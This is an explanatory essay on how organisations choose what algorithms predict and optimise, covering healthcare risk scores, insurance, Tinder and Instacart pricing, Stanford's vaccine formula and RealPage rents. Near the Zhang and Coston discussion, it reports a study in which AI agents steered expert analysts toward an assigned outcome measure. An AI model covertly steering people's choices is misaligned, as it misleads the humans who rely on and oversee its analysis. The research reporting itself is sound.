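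Later researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets. It needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to find which of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions was the least biased target. In Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes, the standard cost-based model is more likely to miss high-risk patients if they are Black. The best model in *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost* reversed that gap without flagging more people by mistake.

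Changing the target may not be enough if the new one is also biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the 2019 case to examine which facts about patients a model should use when its target is flawed. Giving the model more information can make the problem worse. If people who live far from a clinic get less care, adding distance to a cost model makes its forecasts more accurate by lowering the scores of people who already struggle to see a doctor.

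*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict. If an algorithm fails the test, its designers need to reconsider the problem they gave it, regardless of how its results compare between groups. A company that adds a fairness constraint to its pricing software could satisfy that constraint and still be measuring the wrong thing.

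### Insurance and predicted risk

Insurers openly charge people according to their predicted risk. Under actuarial fairness, each customer pays in proportion to that risk. The competing principle is solidarity, under which people at low risk help pay for people at high risk.

Suppose an insurer expects 100 customers to claim $600 each this year and another 100 to claim $1,800 each. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, actuarially fair premiums are $600 for the first group and $1,800 for the second. Under a solidarity scheme, everyone pays $1,200. Both schemes raise the $240,000 needed for claims.

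Supporters of actuarial fairness can point out that low-risk customers may refuse to pay double their expected claims. If half of them leave, the shared premium must rise to $1,400, which gives the rest more reason to leave. Risk-based premiums can also encourage people to drive carefully or fix a leaking roof. But nobody chooses an inherited disease, and better predictions leave less risk to share. An insurer that could predict every claim perfectly would charge each customer the full cost of their own losses, which would make insurance pointless.

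Actuarial fairness also needs proxies. An insurer can't observe anyone's true risk, so it uses averages for groups, such as people of the same age or sex. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so collect more. But many women die younger than the average man. Women who worked there sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the department had discriminated against them. The European Union's later ban on different insurance premiums for men and women likewise puts equal treatment ahead of a more accurate price.

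Insurance based on solidarity still needs predictions. Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers over $450 billion a year to cover more than half of its members. If it paid the same for everyone, insurers would try to avoid sick people. It therefore pays more for members with higher predicted costs, which its formula calculates from their demographics and diagnoses, as Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains.

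The officials who designed the formula made spending its target, as the maker of the hospital software did. If a group has received too little care in the past, the formula can treat that low spending as normal and pay insurers too little to improve the group's care. Researchers at Stanford developed two formulas meant to make spending fairer for racial and ethnic minorities. They found that Medicare could make payments fairer without making its predictions worse overall. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the changes, which are still only proposed, could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system.

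### Age as a measure of ability to pay

In March 2015, the dating app Tinder introduced a paid version called Tinder Plus. According to a lawsuit by Allan Candelore, a subscriber in California, it cost $19.99 a month for people aged 30 or over and $9.99 or $14.99 for younger people. A Tinder vice president told a news site that the company's tests had found that younger users were just as excited about the service but "more budget constrained". In court, Tinder argued that youth was "a reasonable proxy for economic disadvantage".

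Tinder used age to stand for income, and income to stand for willingness to pay. Its price tests couldn't show whether younger users had less money or just had more free alternatives. Tinder's explanation that younger users had smaller budgets also made a profitable price sound like a concession to the poor.

The trial court accepted Tinder's explanation and dismissed the case, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc* (2018). The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act protects individuals from arbitrary discrimination by businesses. Quoting the Supreme Court's pension ruling, the judges held that "even a true generalization about the class" can't justify treating someone as typical of it. They thought it inconceivable that the law would let a grocer charge an unemployed 31-year-old twice as much as an employed 28-year-old because people over 30 generally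 earn more.

The judges also declined to follow a 2015 ruling that had allowed a luxury health club to give a discount to people aged 18 to 29. The plaintiff in that case had offered evidence that age was a weak guide to income even for the groups the club had chosen, since 28-year-olds had a median income at least as high as that of people aged 33, 35, 41 or anywhere from 51 to 89.

The Tinder ruling was about whether Candelore's complaint could proceed, so the judges made no finding about how Tinder set its prices. They left companies other ways to charge people different amounts. Tinder could sell a cheaper version with fewer features, or offer a discount for buying several months in advance, as long as customers of any age could choose it. Discounts for children and older people could remain, because legislation already supported special treatment for them. Lexis Legal News (2018) reports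 that on May 9 the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

A supporter of progressive pricing might regret the ruling, because if users over 30 do earn more, a lower price for younger people could, on average, charge less to those who earn less. The court gave more weight to the older person with little money, who could do nothing to qualify for the lower price. But its reasoning depends on age being a legally protected personal characteristic, so the ruling doesn't in itself make prices based on browsing history unlawful, although they also treat people as typical of a group.

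### Stanford's points for a vaccine

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. The formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training), although many of them were treating Covid patients every day. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that higher-ranking doctors with a lower risk of catching the virus from patients were selected instead.

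Stanford's vaccine formula gave points for age, job and criteria in state health guidelines, up to a maximum of 3.48, according to the AI Incident Database. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists the job measures, which included how common Covid-19 was in each role and department, and the role's share of all the tests Stanford had carried out. The share of tests is an odd measure of danger, because larger groups take more tests. A role in which 1,000 people each took one test would score higher than one in which 100 people each took five.

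Resident doctors lost points in Stanford's vaccine formula because they were young and had no assigned "location", such as a particular nursing unit, according to an email cited in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Without a location, they scored zero on that part of the formula. A resident who moves between wards may face more infected patients than someone who stays in one place, but Stanford's officials had assumed that age and a recorded workplace would show who was in danger.

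Stanford's chief residents wrote that the hospital's leaders had admitted the error on December 15 but hadn't corrected it before vaccinations began on December 18. About 100 residents and fellows protested that day, and a hospital director told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Stanford's chief medical officer apologized. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* describes how the hospital then abandoned the formula. One resident told the newspaper that administrators had left residents, senior doctors and department chairs out of the decision.

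Blaming the algorithm made the failure sound more mysterious than it was. People had written every rule in the formula, which used no machine learning. Karen Hao, who covered the story for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that the formula wasn't very complex. If anyone had counted the residents on the list before using it, the problem would have been obvious.

### Imperfect proxies and imperfect people

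People who build these systems can fairly reply that every proxy is imperfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also says that some measurement bias is inevitable. Obermeyer and colleagues found a better proxy than total cost, but even the count of chronic conditions has the same weakness as cost, since people who rarely see a doctor have more undiagnosed illnesses. If the patient who costs $5,000 has four conditions but only three appear in the records, a cut-off of four excludes that patient again.

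How excusable an imperfect proxy is depends partly on why it is imperfect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes what nobody can observe, such as all the crimes people commit, from what someone could measure but usually doesn't, such as each patient's detailed health needs. A hospital that uses the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their needs because detailed assessments are expensive has decided how much accuracy is worth paying for. A proxy is hardest to excuse when its errors repeatedly harm the same disadvantaged people and a better measure is already in the database.

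Human judgment may also do worse than a model with a better target. In the 2019 study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the program were Black, after doctors had considered the scores and whatever else they knew. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%, so a model that predicted health would have done much more than the doctors did to correct the bias. But the cost scores had already determined which patients the doctors considered, so the study didn't test doctors working alone.

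Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that abandoning such tools would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". The evidence supports keeping them if hospitals change the target. People choose what the formulas count, so there is less support for treating people and formulas as rivals. At UCSF Medical Center, a group of staff studied the vaccine guidelines and put employees with the most patient contact first, including janitors, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Patient contact is also a proxy, but it tracks the risk of infection much more closely than age or a recorded workplace does.

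Analysts now also ask AI models to help choose what to predict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction software for child welfare, health care and employment, using records in which earlier decisions had affected the outcomes. For example, if intensive care kept a patient well, that patient looks low-risk in the records, and software trained on those records may deny the same care to the next person who needs it. Under suitable conditions, a designer can avoid this by training the software only on records of people who didn't get the extra help.

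Without a hint, the six older models never dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or health-care tasks. Five newer models did in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care ones. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanations but didn't fix it in the code. When the researchers spelled out the target, the key assumption and the method, the success rate was 99% to 100%.

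A human reviewer may not catch a poorly chosen measure. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favor, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure. A hospital or insurer could therefore end up using a target that its experts approved because an AI agent steered them to it.

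## Testing prices and rules on live customers

A company that isn't sure about an assumption can run a live test, in which it assigns real customers or workers to different versions of a price or rule, usually at random and without telling them. Software companies call a test with two versions an A/B test. In 2015, ZipRecruiter ran a live test of ten monthly prices on small firms.

### How a test picks a price

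Suppose an online grocer sells a box of cereal for $4.00 and wonders whether to charge $4.60. Its software shows each visitor one of the two prices at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in income, appetite and everything else. If there are enough visitors, a difference in what the groups buy almost certainly comes from the price.

The grocer must then choose an outcome to measure and a rule for acting on it. It measures revenue per visitor and keeps whichever price brings in more. At $4.00, 50% of visitors buy, so revenue is $2.00 per visitor. At $4.60, 45% buy, so revenue is $2.07 per visitor. The grocer therefore charges everyone $4.60.

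Judging the test by a different outcome changes which option wins. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a box costs the grocer $3.00 and that the people who drop out would have paid $4.30 on average.

| Outcome per 1,000 visitors | At $4.00 | At $4.60 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000 | $2,070 | $4.60 |
| Profit | $500 | $720 | $4.60 |
| Boxes sold | 500 | 450 | $4.00 |
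| Customers' surplus, compared with $4.00 | $0 | −$285 | $4.00 |
| Profit plus the change in surplus | $500 | $435 | $4.00 |

The first three rows come straight from the sales records, but the last two require estimating what people would have paid. That is one reason companies rarely judge a price by its effect on customers, apart from whether they want to.

The grocer also can't tell from its records which customers refused at $4.60 but would have bought at $4.00, because each visitor saw only one price. The missing 50 buyers may have picked another brand, or they may have had only $4.20 to spend. To compare results for richer and poorer customers, the grocer would need data about their incomes. A promise to use no personal data protects customers' privacy, but it also stops the grocer from finding out whether the higher price mainly excludes people with little money.

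If $4.60 really earns seven cents more per visitor than $4.00, a test with only 1,000 visitors per price would still show $4.00 earning more almost one time in four, by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the grocer needs almost 15,000 visitors per price. The fall in buyers is easier to detect, since a gap of 50 buyers between two groups of 1,000 visitors meets the same standard. A small test can therefore give good evidence that fewer people buy at the higher price but poor evidence that the grocer earns more. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, much like the engineer choosing the threshold for a heart scan.

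The length of the test matters as well. The higher price earns 3.5% more per visitor, but that gain disappears if annoyed customers make 3.4% fewer visits over the following year, a drop that a one-week test would miss.

A company can add a second condition, such as rejecting any price that lowers the share of customers who buy by more than three percentage points. The grocer would then keep $4.00. Such a condition gives customers some weight, although someone still has to choose it and set the limit. Without it, a test can confirm that the grocer was right about revenue, but it can't establish whether revenue was a good goal.

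### Systems that never stop testing

In an ordinary test, half the visitors see the lower-earning version until the end. Many companies prefer a system that shifts people toward the better-earning version as results come in. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines, because a gambler facing several has to decide when to stop trying them all and stick with one.

One common method goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who had medical treatments in mind. The software repeatedly calculates the probability that each version is the best and shows that version to the same share of new visitors. If the grocer's first 1,000 visitors at each price behave as in the example, $4.60 has about a 77% chance of earning more, so about 77% of the next visitors see it. As evidence builds up, the software shows nearly everyone the price that earns more.

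In a medical trial, this method moves patients toward the treatment that is working better for them, while the grocer uses the same mathematics to move shoppers toward the price that is working better for the grocer. The argument that adaptive testing spares people from the worse option therefore applies only if the people and the company agree on which option is worse. A manager may also have no final result to review, because the system has already changed the price.

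Repeated tests can turn into personalized pricing. The economics blogger rjapplin describes a seller that tracks one customer, raising the price after each purchase and lowering it after each refusal. Suppose the most the customer would pay is $68, but the seller knows only that the limit is between $0 and $100. The seller tries $50 (the customer buys), $75 (refuses), $62.50 (buys), $68.75 (refuses) and $65.63 (buys). After five offers, the seller knows the customer's limit to within about $3.

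The argument assumes that the customer's limit never changes and that the customer doesn't learn to refuse to get a better offer. Neither assumption is safe for groceries, and the method would fail if there were a rival shop. But the argument does show that a random test becomes personal pricing when the company links the results to individuals and uses them again.

### Instacart's grocery prices

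The best-documented recent case is Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' stores. In 2022 it bought Eversight, which makes price-testing software. It began offering tests to retailers in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart told retailers that the software could raise sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. It also assured them on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

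Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports an investigation into these tests. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, they ran five tests at three Safeway stores and two Target stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio.

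In each test, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices but didn't buy anything. Most joined by video call from around the country. One group sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Washington Safeway, and their results looked just like the others. The investigators mostly chose in-store pickup so delivery wouldn't affect the prices.

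About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

News reports differ on the number of shoppers. Carroll, in *Instacart’s controversial pricing experiment is now off the menu*, writes that all 437 saw pricing experiments, while Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, gives a figure of about 200. According to Groundwork's methods section, 437 people sent in prices, but many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store. The investigators analyzed 193 submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room, and the published percentages describe only those shoppers. Another 88 volunteers checked two products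 at 15 retailers in November and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts, but the main results don't include that check.

Most shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices throughout the cart, with seven such groups at the Saint Paul Target. If the software had randomized each item separately, a shopper who paid more for eggs would often have paid less for pasta, and most of the differences would have canceled out. Because it grouped shoppers instead, the same Seattle basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Across the five tests, basket totals differed by about 7% on average.

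### Where the $1,200 came from

The most widely repeated figure from the investigation is $1,200 a year. Instacart estimated on its website that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. Groundwork calculated the $1,200 by taking about 7% of that total.

The result is the yearly difference in spending between a household that always gets the expensive basket and one that always gets the cheap one. Groundwork's summary accurately calls it a possible "cost swing," but elsewhere the report overstates it by saying a household will spend an extra $1,200 if it encounters the average price differences. A household in the most expensive group half the time and the cheapest group the other half would pay about $610 more than one always in the cheapest.

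Even that comparison uses the lowest test price as the normal price. In its reply, *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, Instacart says that the tests showed some customers prices slightly above the earlier price and others prices slightly below it. If so, the extra cost to an average household during a test could have been close to zero. Instacart also objects that the investigators extrapolated a full year's cost from one unusual basket and a set of short tests. These are good objections to using $1,200 as an estimate of what a typical family lost.

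The investigators didn't know the prices before the tests, so they couldn't say how many shoppers paid extra because of the tests. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at the top price of $4.89 and 8% saw them at $3.99. More than a third of shoppers got a discount if the usual price was $4.89, but 92% paid extra if it was $3.99. Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price is therefore compatible with the investigators' finding that most saw more than the lowest price.

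Neither side's figures cover what happened after a test. If the grocer in the earlier example tests $4.60 for a week and then charges everyone $4.60 for a year, nearly all the cost to customers comes after the test. Instacart says such tests can help retailers find where to lower prices for everyone, and some may have done so. But its reply gives no figures on how often prices fell, and the company had advertised the software to retailers as a way to raise profits. In March 2026, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Instacart for documents on how its pricing software and experiments had affected revenue, prices and profits. Those documents would be much better evidence than the $1,200 estimate.

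### Random prices and personal data

Instacart says that the tests were random and used no personal, demographic or behavioral data, and that it assigned customers to groups by product category and store location. The investigation offers limited support for this. Groundwork and its partners compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, where they had the data, past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. But 193 volunteers at five stores aren't enough to rule out a subtle pattern, and they weren't representative of the country.

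*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two people from the organizations behind the investigation, points out that Eversight's patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart answered that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The price comparison favors Instacart on this point, and it is stronger evidence than a patent because it shows what the company did rather than what it might do.

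One finding is harder to explain as a simple price test. Every shopper at the Seattle Safeway saw a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. Groundwork couldn't determine why. If shoppers had seen different prices before the sale, each figure might have been true for some of them. If they hadn't, at least two of the three were false, and showing people false information is wrong in itself, whether or not a company does it at random.

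### The end of the tests

Instacart first defended the tests, but on December 22, 2025, 13 days after Groundwork published its findings, it announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that it was ending all item price tests immediately. It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. The company wouldn't tell the Associated Press how many customers the tests had affected.

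Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test different promotions on different customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). In pricing principles published in 2026, Instacart promised never to use personal information to set item prices but said it would keep offering personalized coupons. It says coupons are fundamentally different because they only ever lower the price. Yet if one shopper gets a $1 coupon for a $5 box of cereal and the next doesn't, they pay $4 and $5, just as they might have in a price test. The coupon is easier to defend if the cereal would still have been priced at $5 without it, but shoppers can't check that.

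On December 17, 2025, before the tests ended, Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing software. The FTC wouldn't confirm this, but told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed" by press accounts of the company's practices. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that week was about delivery fees and subscriptions, not price tests.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a wider inquiry into personalized prices and pay. It sent orders to Instacart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Delta, United, JetBlue, Target and Walmart. James (2026) explains in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the answers are due around mid-December 2026.

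Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC wants to know the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind individual prices and pay. The agency's main concern is personal data. If Instacart's account is right, its old tests aren't a clear example of what the FTC is looking for, although companies' answers may show what they do with the results of such tests. DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*, and would then decide whether to keep Instacart's pricing promises.

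### Amazon's DVDs

Amazon had a similar experience in September 2000, with the DVD prices that led Paul Krugman to complain about people paying more because of who they are. Amazon said that it had varied the discounts at random and hadn't used customer data. If that was true, the customers who paid more did so by chance rather than because of who they were.

People were angry anyway, which suggests that leaving personal data out of a price test doesn't remove every objection to it. Some customers may not have believed Amazon, but a person can believe the draw was fair and still ask why Amazon held one. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the test a mistake because it had created uncertainty for customers.

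Amazon refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each, or about $21,000 in total. It also promised that if it ran such a test again, everyone who bought the item would end up paying the lowest test price. In its 2025 announcement, Instacart offered no refunds for past tests.

Amazon's refund promise is a cheap way to make a test fairer. The cereal grocer would refund 60 cents to each person who bought at $4.60, or $270 per 1,000 visitors. But people who refused to pay $4.60 would still go without their cereal, and customers who know about the refund in advance may buy at a price they would otherwise refuse, which spoils the test.

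### Whether customers have agreed

In Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), Lindsay Owens, who runs the group's advocacy arm, said that companies shouldn't treat consumers "like lab rats." Companies testing prices seldom tell customers about the test or get their agreement, though medical researchers normally have to do both when they run a trial.

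Defenders of price tests can argue that shoppers agree to the part that matters, because they see the price before they pay and can refuse it. They can add that retailers have always tried out prices, and that testing a difference of a few cents on crackers is nothing like testing a drug. Telling shoppers about a test would also change their behavior, since a shopper who knows that someone else may be paying $3.99 might refuse to pay $4.89.

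That last point also counts against the defense, because if people would act differently once they knew about the test, then knowing about it matters to them. A shopper who accepts $4.89 has agreed to the price, but not to helping the store learn how much more it can charge.

The best-known dispute about consent to corporate testing was over Facebook's news feed, not prices. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds, hiding some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The experiment drew a furious reaction, although the measured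 effect was tiny.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. *Forbes* then reported that Facebook had added research to the uses listed in that policy four months after the test. The journal's editors published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. They noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

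Facebook's users had less protection than Instacart's shoppers in one respect, because they couldn't see what Facebook had changed or refuse it. But Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, using a formula that nobody had agreed to in any detail. The test gave researchers some idea of how such choices affect people, and Facebook published the results. Instacart's shoppers could see every price, but the results of its testing went to the retailers.

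Companies have options between full consent and secrecy. They can tell customers that they run price tests and let them opt out. Carroll reports that Senator Chuck Schumer asked the FTC to push for clearer on-screen warnings to shoppers who are in a price test. Companies can also test only prices below the usual one. Or they can vary prices by store or by week. This takes longer, because stores and weeks differ in many ways besides price, but everyone shopping in the same place at the same time pays the same.

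### Do people dislike experiments or what companies test?

People may simply dislike being experimented on. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. Participants often approved of giving either of two policies to everyone but disapproved of a test to compare them. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to remember safety steps. It can print the steps on every doctor's badge, hang them on a poster in every room, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and see which saves more lives.

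In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) concluded the opposite, that people object to bad policies rather than to experiments. In six studies, participants judged either a change in company policy or an experiment that tested such changes. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they disliked the experiment less than that policy.

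They also offered an explanation for the earlier result. Suppose Ann rates the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 3, while Ben rates the badge 3 and the poster 5. Each policy averages 4. If both judge the test by the policy they like less, each gives it a 3. The test's average is then lower than either policy's, even though neither Ann nor Ben objects to experiments.

Settling this requires asking the same people about all three options. Heck and colleagues (2020), a team that included Meyer, did so in five further studies with 1,955 participants, and many people still objected to a test after approving of both policies. So some dislike of experiments seems to be real. The studies by Mislavsky and colleagues show that it isn't universal and that it depends heavily on what a company tests.

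The objection is more reasonable for price tests than in the hospital example. Charging everyone $4.00 or everyone $4.60 treats shoppers equally, but the test charges two people different amounts at the same moment. Someone who accepts both prices but rejects the test may care about equal treatment and have no prejudice against experiments.

### The untested alternative

A company that imposes a rule without testing it is also running an experiment, in a sense, but without a comparison group and often without keeping records. Michelle Meyer, the legal scholar who led the 2019 study, has called it an illusion that people are safer when a company applies an untested practice to everyone than when it tries the practice on half of them. If a manager raises the cereal's price to $4.60 on a hunch, all 10,000 visitors that week face the higher price and together lose about $2,850 of surplus, compared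 with about $1,425 if the manager tests the price on half of them.

This argument is strong when customers and the company want the same thing, as patients and hospitals do with safety steps, but it is weaker for prices. If the manager would otherwise have left the cereal at $4.00, the test costs customers $1,425 in the first week and, once the company adopts the higher price, $2,850 every week after that.

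Allocation rules often fall between these cases. Suppose a dental practice can fill canceled appointments either by texting everyone on the waiting list and giving the slot to whoever replies first, or by calling patients in order of how long they have waited. Testing both seems better than guessing, because the wrong choice could leave chairs empty or people in pain for longer than necessary, and the practice might never notice. But if the practice counts only the slots it fills, texting will probably look better, because someone nearly always replies within minutes. The practice also has to record who gets the slots and how long everyone else waits, so that it can tell whether they are going to people who can check their phones at work while a bus driver with a toothache keeps missing out.

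## Who inside and outside the firm sets the values

A dentist with a small practice might personally choose the rule for filling canceled appointments, the measure of success, and the software. In a large company, different people make these decisions. Executives set a goal, managers and analysts decide how to measure it, and engineers pick the data. A supplier may have written the software years earlier for another company.

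### How a goal becomes a number

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this process in a project at "CarCorp," which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at CarCorp's American parent company, which they call DataVector.

CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of these sales leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as someone the dealer would finance, so the software would match each person with the dealer most likely to offer them financing.

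Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team used credit scores instead. It had scores for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

Each step made practical sense, but the last version treats people very differently from the first. Suppose someone has a score of 480 and a steady job, and only one local dealer would lend to them. Matching would send them to that dealer, while the cut-off would drop them. But matching would also reproduce any prejudice in dealers' past decisions, and a cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they would once have ignored. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer.

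Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system. The shortage of data and the cost of buying more shaped it far more than anyone's moral views did. The team halted the project because its predictions for people near the cut-off were barely better than chance. This is only one project, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

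Passi and Barocas also discuss a pricing case in which the goal looks suspect. Some American colleges estimate how large a discount would win over each applicant. A college can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of the fees. One writer they cite blames the goal, since a college that wanted the most diverse class would have gotten a different answer. Another thinks the technology encourages colleges to ask this sort of question. Passi and Barocas reply that both accounts leave out the staff who decide what a good student is and how much fee income to give up for better students.

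### What managers hand over

Managers usually keep some control over pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), Spann, Bertini and colleagues surveyed 71 pricing managers, mostly at large firms. About two-thirds worked for companies that used algorithms to price at least some products, but around half of those companies changed prices once a quarter or less often. The managers volunteered through a professional network and LinkedIn, so they may not be typical.

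Spann and colleagues also studied a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums. Its software might calculate that the most profitable prices are $10 for a plush raccoon and $90 for a plush penguin. Managers ruled out such gaps between similar toys and limited both overnight price changes and the number of changes per week. They may have set these limits out of fairness or out of fear of angry parents, and we can't tell which from the settings.

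Pricing software from a supplier can also lower prices. Spann and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb, which offers hosts a pricing tool. Only 22.5% of the properties in the sample used it. Hosts who adopted it set prices 5.7% lower, and their revenue rose by 8.6%.

### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each type of flat every day. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued it, alleging that it helped competing landlords align their rents. Their complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes in detail how the software worked. RealPage hasn't admitted the allegations.

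According to the complaint, the software collected private data from landlords, including the rents their tenants had agreed to pay. Every night it forecast how many flats in a building would be empty and how many people would apply for them. It compared the building with similar ones nearby and estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each rent.

The software also calculated a minimum and maximum market rent from competitors' leases. It could recommend a rent above the maximum but never one below the minimum. If the range was $1,900 to $2,300, it might suggest $2,350 for a popular flat but never $1,850 for an unpopular one. When competitors' rents rose, it could recommend an increase even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

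A property manager could accept many price recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a business reason for each. A preference for a different price wasn't enough. If a RealPage adviser disagreed with the manager, the dispute went to the manager's boss.

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a $2,000 rent could rise by $60 overnight, or by $160 in a week, without anyone reviewing it. RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch the feature on with the limits at zero, and then persuade them to widen the limits.

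The two sides disagree about how much influence this had. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that RealPage has said landlords accept its recommendations less than half the time. The complaint gives a similar figure but points out that RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final price is within 1% of it.

| Final price within | If the software recommends $2,000 | Share of prices |
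|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40% to 50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

The wider ranges can exaggerate the software's influence because rents don't usually change much from one day to the next. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's price would often be within 5% of its recommendation.

### "Too much empathy"

Jeffrey Roper, one of the main developers of RealPage's YieldStar program, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to and hesitated to raise rents. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he said, adding that this was one reason for moving pricing off-site. ProPublica's reporter gave a slightly different account in a radio interview broadcast by KHSU (2022), saying that a developer had attributed the worry about empathy to property managers. It is unclear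 whether RealPage brought this attitude to its clients or sold them what they already wanted.

RealPage's system discouraged bargaining while aiming for more revenue. Taking the decision away from leasing agents can protect tenants who are shy or whom an agent dislikes, because agents may sympathize most with tenants who are like them or who bargain well. But a landlord could fix prices in advance and still lower them for tenants in hardship.

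The software also seems to have changed some landlords' goals. In 2017, RealPage's chief executive described a large property company that had tried to keep 97% or 98% of its flats occupied. After it began using YieldStar, it operated at 95% and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. In a building with 100 flats, that could mean going from 98 tenants paying $2,000 to 95 paying about $2,130, which would increase the landlord's revenue by about 3%.

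The chief executive said that managers found this hard to accept at first. According to the complaint, RealPage's contracts encouraged the same change. Landlords who used its pricing advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to adjust leasing agents' commissions to match.

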